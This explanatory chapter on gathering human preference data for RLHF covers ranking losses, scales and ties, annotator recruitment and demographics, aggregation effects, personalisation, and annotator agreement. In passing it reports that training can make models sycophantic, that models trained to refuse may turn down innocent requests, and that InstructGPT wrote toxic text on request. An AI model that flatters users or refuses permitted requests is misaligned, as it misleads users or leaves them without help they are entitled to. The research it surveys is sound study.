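A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of neighbours in the list determine the other 28. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent choices would. A ranking of four responses conveys at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent choices.

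Ouyang and colleagues ran into this when they shuffled all their pairs into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the reward model trained on the same text up to eight times in a single pass. It overfitted, which means that it learned the particular examples at the expense of predicting new ones. The team solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, with the loss

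$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs that the $K$ responses form. Dividing by the number of pairs means that a prompt with 36 counts no more than a prompt with six. Training is also faster, because the reward model has to score each response only once.

Meta showed its annotators only two responses at a time, mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts. An annotator can read two responses to each of four prompts in the time it takes to read nine responses to one prompt. For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which annotators improved the response they had just chosen, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected.

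### Scales and ties

An annotator can rate each response separately or say which of two is better and by how much. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. Lambert gives examples of scales for comparing two responses, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and Anthropic's early eight-point scale, which had no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response.

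Allowing ties lets annotators be honest when they see no clear difference, but the usual training loss can't use ties. InstructGPT's interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues then dropped them from the reward model's training. If annotators have to choose, every pair produces a label, though some labels will be little better than random. Llama 2's annotators had to pick a response but could mark it as "negligibly better" or "unsure", and the reward models predicted only about 55% of the choices marked this way correctly.

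Meta also tried to use the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference in scores, so that the loss for a pair became $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$. With a margin of 1, a winner that is ahead by 1 adds as much to the loss as a dead heat would without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The small margin ran from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for the weakest preference, and the large one from 3 to 0. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that the reward model for helpfulness predicted correctly:

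| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin's overall gain was at most half a percentage point, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. Instead, Meta trained only on pairs where the annotator had chosen one of the two strongest levels on the scale. If near-ties become more common as models improve, as they did with Llama 2, this rule discards a growing share of the annotators' comparisons.

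People may also use the same scale differently. HelpSteer3 uses a six-level scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled general, scientific and coding prompts, mostly chose the middle strength, "better". Judgements from Translated, whose annotators handled languages other than English, clustered around the centre of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

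### What a comparison cannot express

Comparisons that don't record how strongly annotators prefer a response can favour the type they value less on average, as a simple example from research on RLHF's limits shows. Annotators always value type A responses at 1. They value type B responses at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, where they overlook B's merits. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would therefore give A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, and collecting more comparisons would not correct this.

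Data that record only which response won each comparison also omit how much each prompt matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style only 0.2. They prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always find the model its developer would prefer. Two developers may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their data would be identical, so the algorithm would give them the same model even if they would want different ones.

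Such trade-offs occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of DPO, the average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Researchers have mostly avoided asking annotators for numbers because they feared the numbers would be noisy and tiring to produce. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected answers from five people on each of more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts aren't pure noise, although the second model had no amounts to learn from. The data also has flaws. In the randomly picked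 example of a highly valued improvement, the rejected response is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error that had presumably replaced the model's text.

### Long conversations

Llama 3's annotators talked with the models and chose a reply at every turn. Lambert explains that the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply, and developers then split it into separate examples, each with everything said up to that point as its prompt. This produces several comparisons from one conversation, but they overlap, and Lambert warns that careless splitting can bias the data.

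Wang and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the last reply in each conversation. They also wanted no text written by ChatGPT in the dataset, so they had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies but left the user's messages unchanged. As a result, a user could appear to thank the assistant for something it had not said. The team checked about a hundred of these conversations and found such mismatches rare.

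With both methods, people judge one reply at a time. When they judge a whole sequence, they can focus on the result or on the decisions that led to it, and a good result can follow from poor decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using pairs of short clips of a vehicle collecting coins on its way to a goal. The vehicle may earn more points in one clip but be driven better in the other. Training people to apply one standard brought their choices closer to it, and in some conditions changing only the wording of the question did too. The training didn't always carry over to a new task. The experiments did not involve chatbots, but they suggest that the preferences people express depend partly on how researchers ask for them.

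### Instructions as a choice of values

The written instructions determine what "better" means when good qualities conflict. OpenAI published part of the instructions for InstructGPT, under which responses should be helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. But annotators should prefer a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they should choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

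These instructions, however, were for the final evaluation. When labelling the training data, annotators had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used to judge the finished assistant. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about", but that training for them would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. The right answer varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. The priorities used in training are probably one reason why InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

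Meta dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and safety by giving Llama 2's annotators separate guidelines for each and training a separate reward model on each kind of data. It also excluded from the safety data every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. Meta's view of what people want therefore overrode those annotators' choices.

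HelpSteer3's guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Within correctness, following the prompt comes before factual accuracy, and the seriousness of errors matters more than their number. For a prompt asking who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets the date and city right. If two responses seem equal, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one, a matter of taste that the guidelines decide for everyone who trains on the data.

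### What the HelpSteer datasets disclose

Outsiders can rarely examine any of these choices. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, from 2024, had 9,125 comparisons, all in English and none about code. The 2025 release is more than four times as large and covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English.

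Wang and colleagues name both vendors and publish the guidelines. They used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators judged each pair and gave a short written reason for their choice. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot. The team dropped any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it took the three judgements closest to each other and averaged them, or discarded the pair if those three were far apart. Some averages rounded to zero, which produced ties even though the scale did not let annotators choose one. The tied pairs are in the published data, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

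The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the dataset is off-policy for almost anyone who uses it now. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests, about ten points higher than earlier reward models. But these tests use a fixed set of responses, so they don't measure how accurate the reward models remain once a new policy starts training against them.

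## Choosing annotators and combining their judgements

Annotators can disagree about which response is better even when their instructions are detailed. The model learns from their judgements, so its developer has to decide whom to recruit and what to do when they disagree.

### Screening

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag text that might provoke strong negative feelings, rank model responses, and write replies to prompts that needed tact. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They scored the written replies from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6, though they treated both cut-offs as flexible. They also wanted a team that could recognise offence to many kinds of people. Because they could not legally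 hire by demographic group, they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offence.

Testing candidates for agreement with the researchers removes careless ones, but also careful ones who disagree with them. The researchers' views also shaped the data through the instructions they wrote and the difficult cases they settled in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not with human values in general. They kept the team of annotators small to stay in close contact with it. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons, so the data rarely shows whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

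According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic looked for strong writers because it believed they would better judge which response was helpful or harmless. Bai and colleagues gave the most important tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork and the rest from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where they had earned a "Masters" qualification. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mostly trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour.

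### The early annotators

Both companies published the results of anonymous surveys of their annotators:

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic, select workers (28) | Anthropic, general workers (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

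Just over half of OpenAI's respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. These figures are rough because fewer than half of the contractors replied. The annotators for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries were more likely to be white and American, according to figures from Stiennon and colleagues, so the mix can change a good deal between projects at the same company.

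A group's share of the annotators can also differ widely from its share of the data. Mechanical Turk workers made up about half of Anthropic's select group but supplied 80% to 85% of its comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more tasks and had an incentive to finish conversations quickly. In a related Anthropic project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of the 324 people paid to attack a model with harmful requests produced roughly 80% of the attacks. A developer who wants a representative dataset therefore has to balance the number of judgements from each group as well as the number of people.

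### Whether the annotators change the model

The best-known evidence comes from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with $N$ answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the match is

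$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the averages for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, an assistant trained with human feedback:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
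| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The shift towards liberal and wealthy people that Santurkar and colleagues describe is only relative. The assistant matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, but the match fell least for liberals and high earners. It fell mainly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real groups disagree among themselves. On contentious subjects, the model gave the most common view among liberals and moderates as if they all held it. For example, its answers showed near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden.

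The groups closest to OpenAI's assistants resembled the InstructGPT annotators in some ways, such as being highly educated. But Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the annotators caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models. The instructions could also have caused it, as could the change of base model, since OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later one than davinci. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its base models. All nine models, including the base models, matched people over 65 poorly, so the annotators cannot be the only reason for that gap.

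In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores. Annotators may have rated the dialect lower, the preference data may have included too little of it for the reward models to learn from, or the base models may have picked up the bias in pretraining.

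One way to isolate the effect of the annotators is to have different people judge the same models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, often about their values or a controversial subject. Participants rated the responses on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what made a response good. Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the US. Some of this variation is probably noise, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

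Kirk and colleagues then simulated a choice that developers make by letting groups of 100 Americans pick the model they rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited the public less well than the choices of representative groups. Groups of white participants picked models that suited the population as a whole better than representative groups' choices did, but left non-white people worse off. No model suited most people. In the US sample, even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among up to four responses.

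Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, went further and trained models on the judgements of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who rated responses from a common set of 1,761, all to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group:

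- Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.
- Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points.
- Training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised emotional awareness by 4.6 points.

This is the clearest evidence that the choice of annotators changes the model, because the base models, prompts, responses and definitions were the same for every group. The effects are modest, and another AI model, GPT-4o mini, measured them. They also don't show that one group has better judgement. Black and conservative participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less.

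On ordinary requests, the choice of annotator may matter less. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Annotators who had skipped the screening test and produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did, but they came from the same two vendors, so the result is weak evidence about people those vendors don't reach.

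### How training enlarges a majority

The way developers combine judgements can matter more than whom they recruit. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and 60% of annotators prefer A while 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, which is small and accurately describes the disagreement. The policy then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, the best policy has

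$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the trained policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Even a 55/45 split becomes 88/12. DPO has the same optimum, so leaving out the reward model does not prevent this.

The starting model also has an influence, but a weaker one. If it had given B ten times as often as A, training would still raise A's share to 85%. With the $\beta$ of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the optimal policy would give the minority's answer about once in 640 million responses. Real training stops well short of the optimum but moves the model in the same direction, which would help to explain why text-davinci-003 was so much more certain than any group of Americans.

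A $\beta$ of 1 would preserve the 60/40 split exactly, but it would also preserve every other disagreement, including those where the minority is wrong. If 90% of annotators spot a factual error and 10% miss it, the policy would still make the error 10% of the time. The formula treats a difference in values and a mistake the same way, because the data contains only the percentages.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

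With more than two responses, pooling annotators' comparisons can rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied comparisons that depend on hidden context, meaning something the data does not record, such as the annotator's background or whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places below it.

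The reason is visible in the Bradley-Terry loss. If annotators compare every pair equally often, and $p_{ij}$ is the share who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, the loss is lowest when, for every $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is the average number of rivals that $i$ beats, which is its Borda count. The right side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

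Suppose that people ask how to descale a kettle, and the model offers a short answer, a full answer and a full answer with a long digression. Of the annotators, 60% are in a hurry and rank them in that order. The other 40% want detail, so they put the full answer first, the digression second and the short answer last. If nobody records which kind of annotator made each comparison, the pooled data looks like this:

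| Response | Beats short | Beats full | Beats digression | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| Digression | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The short answer beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but the full answer gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the digression. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy gives the full answer about 95% of the time. If the developer had left out the digression, which is nobody's first choice, the policy would have given the short answer 98% of the time.

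The full answer is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, and some people favour the Borda count in elections for that reason. But developers don't usually know they are using the Borda count, and its result depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Recording the context can help. Meta avoided mixing judgements of helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each.

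### Keeping every rating

If several people judge each response, the developer can keep their disagreements instead of settling them by a vote. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of preparing the same ratings and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only the first person's rating by 0.146. Training only on responses where everyone agreed reduced it by only 0.039.

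Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the quantity of data may explain part of the result. Each response had about three ratings, and people disagreed on 85% of the responses, so keeping only those with full agreement discarded most of the dataset. Quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects whether the dissenters thought a response mildly or extremely toxic. However, the experiment measured toxicity, not whether the model served people in the minority any better.

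### Broader recruitment

Recruiting a wider range of annotators may not be enough, because people cannot express a different outlook if every response they are offered has a similar one. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. They therefore prompted models to write deliberately different responses before collecting Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same countries. Their experiments showed that such responses made it easier for models to learn varied preferences.

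Recruitment alone does not help if training picks a single best response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable answers. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response.

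That figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The figure does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two responses conceals.

### Separate reward models for groups

A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group, then either let users choose between the resulting assistants or combine them in proportion to each group's share of the population. Ouyang and colleagues suggest building models that can adapt to particular groups, and giving more weight to the judgements of people in a minority when a response affects them most.

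Training a separate reward model for each group assumes that the model represents the group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test, and instead trains on survey data to match the spread of answers to each question. The experiment by Ali and colleagues gives good reason to doubt this assumption, because people of the same sex, ethnic group or political leaning still disagreed widely. A reward model for each group would therefore exaggerate the majority view within that group, which could produce the kind of caricature that Santurkar and colleagues found. They also prompted models to answer as members of particular groups, which usually improved the match a little but did not remove the gaps between groups.

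Some groups of annotators may disagree because they read the question differently, not because their values differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. In such cases, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than a separate reward model for each group.

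### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a single policy for the group it serves worst. With a reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it can give a small group something close to a veto. Suppose one response scores 3 with 95% of people and 0.9 with the other 5%, and a second scores 1 with everyone. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the rule picks the second response, so the large group loses 2 points and the small one gains 0.1.

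Comparing the groups is also difficult because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount could change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to put the scores on a common scale and decide which groups to recognise, and both are judgements about fairness that the annotators' comparisons cannot settle.

### Personalisation

Fitting the model to each user would avoid having to define groups. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by inviting 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later. The researchers had trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant on the PRISM ratings in two ways. One version used ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a set of numbers for each person, equivalent to ten tokens, and placed it before that person's prompts. Without knowing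 which model was which, participants compared both versions with the original assistant and with models given a description of the user in the prompt.

| Model | First choice after one response | Rating compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original assistant | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

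Most of the improvement came from training on ratings from a varied group of people, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. Participants would have paid an extra 43 cents a week for the personalised model and 33 cents for the one trained on everyone's ratings. The describing prompts did badly largely because they led to shorter responses.

The gain may have been small partly because the model had little data on each person, since the original dataset averaged only about 45 ratings per participant. Personalisation may therefore work better for an assistant that someone uses every day. But both kinds of training also made the model more sycophantic, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that adapting models to users' opinions could create echo chambers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before fitting a model to someone's preferences, a developer should check that the person would give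 the same answers again.

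## Checking the labels: disagreement, error and unstable preferences

Two annotators who compare the same pair of responses usually agree about three times out of four. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work on summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

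Recent figures are similar. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 comparisons, with ties allowed. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared documents from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. But in *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, human raters agreed 99.8% of the time, because they only had to mark objective criteria as passed or failed, such as whether a calculated value was within a given tolerance. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how much the question leaves to judgement.

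Measured agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one person called a tie and the other preferred one idea.

Some agreement would occur even if annotators guessed. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

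where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two responses in random order and no ties, $p_e$ is 50%, so agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45 and agreement of 63% gives 0.26.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 pairs of test items and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0, because someone who approved everything without looking would have agreed just as often. The annotators may have been careful, but the data contained too few bad pairs to show whether they would recognise one.

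### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy with some strong assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each annotator finds it with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

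Agreement of 72.6% then means each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right with probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$, or about 93%, at three times the price of a single label. A developer could get the same result with about 2.3 labels per pair by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree.

The estimate is too optimistic if annotators make the same mistakes. When a polished but wrong answer fools everyone, they agree perfectly and a vote changes nothing. It is also too optimistic if errors are concentrated in close pairs, where a third opinion may be as uncertain as the first two. All three situations in the table produce 72.6% agreement:

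| Situation | One annotator is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every pair | 84% | 93% |
| The same, except that everyone is wrong on 10% of pairs | 73% | 82% |
| Everyone is right on 45% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% |

There is good evidence that some classification tasks are harder than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. AI models also agreed less with people on the tasks in the lower-agreement group.

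This affects how to judge a reward model. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of familiar annotators' choices and 69.6% of new annotators' choices. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choice 84% of the time, so these models had plenty of room to improve. If annotators all agreed on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest, no model could do better than 72.6%, and these models were close to the limit. As long as annotators choose independently, the limit lies between 72.6% and 84%.

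To find out where the errors fall, a developer could have ten people judge each of a small set of pairs. If errors were equally likely on every pair, many pairs would split eight to two or nine to one, whereas guessing on close pairs would produce a mixture of unanimous verdicts and even splits.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some are careless, because the task is too hard, because they have different views, or because they have no stable preference. Each calls for a different check and a different remedy:

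| Reason | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Test questions with obvious answers | Discard the annotator's work |
| Task too hard | Responses with a known, hidden error | More time, better tools or more expertise |
| Different views | Repeated pairs, then interviews or written reasons | Clearer instructions, or keeping the views separate |
| No stable preference | Repeated pairs after a delay, reordered or reworded | Allow ties, or give the pair less weight |

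*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how the checks work together. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a scale up to 5. When a pair contained the same response twice, they gave it the top score 46 times out of 48. They also saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, and rated them much as they had before. Yet they agreed with one another less about meaning (a correlation of 0.445) than about form (0.688). Since the annotators were attentive and consistent, they probably had different ideas of what it means for two texts to say the same thing.

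Test questions can remove a substantial part of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because a response was incomplete or the participant had failed an attention check or behaved abnormally in some other way. But obvious test questions catch only people who aren't reading, so someone who skims both responses and picks the one that looks more thorough would pass.

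### Errors that careful annotators miss

The best-known evidence on tasks that are too hard for annotators comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Annotators listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. Some summaries contained a flaw that another annotator had planted and tried to make hard to spot. Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms written by a model.

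The model's criticisms also changed how annotators judged ordinary model-written summaries. Annotators found flaws in 54% of these summaries without the criticisms and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The annotators might have just believed whatever the model told them, so the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to check the annotators' own criticisms. They judged 71% of the criticisms from annotators who had help to be valid, almost the same as the 73% for annotators who had worked alone.

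A majority vote is less reliable than a single annotator at catching errors like these. If each of three annotators has a 27% chance of noticing a flaw, at least two will notice it only 18% of the time, but at least one will notice it 61% of the time. On difficult tasks it may therefore be better to have annotators write down the errors they find and let others check them. The flaws were designed to be hard to spot, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how often annotators notice ordinary errors, but it does show that two people can easily agree because they both missed the same thing.

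### Experts

Hiring experts should reduce errors caused by lack of knowledge, but it doesn't always produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

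The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a common rule of thumb treats values below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

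Carelessness does not explain the pattern. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for being clear about the limits of an AI. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high score. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

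Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging them produces a standard that none of the experts holds. Their criticism of averaging is convincing, but their case that better instructions could not help is less so. A developer could decide whether the assistant must say it is an AI and write that decision into the rating scale. The psychiatrists might still disagree about the policy, but their ratings would measure the same thing. Some of the disagreement also came from differences in how strictly the experts rated. This matters less when raters compare responses, because someone who scores every response a point lower still ranks them in the same order.

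Other studies also suggest that agreement depends on the question. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters using criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists reached substantial agreement about responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that two experts judging emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed them.

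But experts' criteria are hard to write down. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adjusted a model to predict the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's description of their criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote the descriptions after scoring, so they may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons. Or the method for adjusting the model may have handled longer descriptions badly.

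### Whether there is a preference to record

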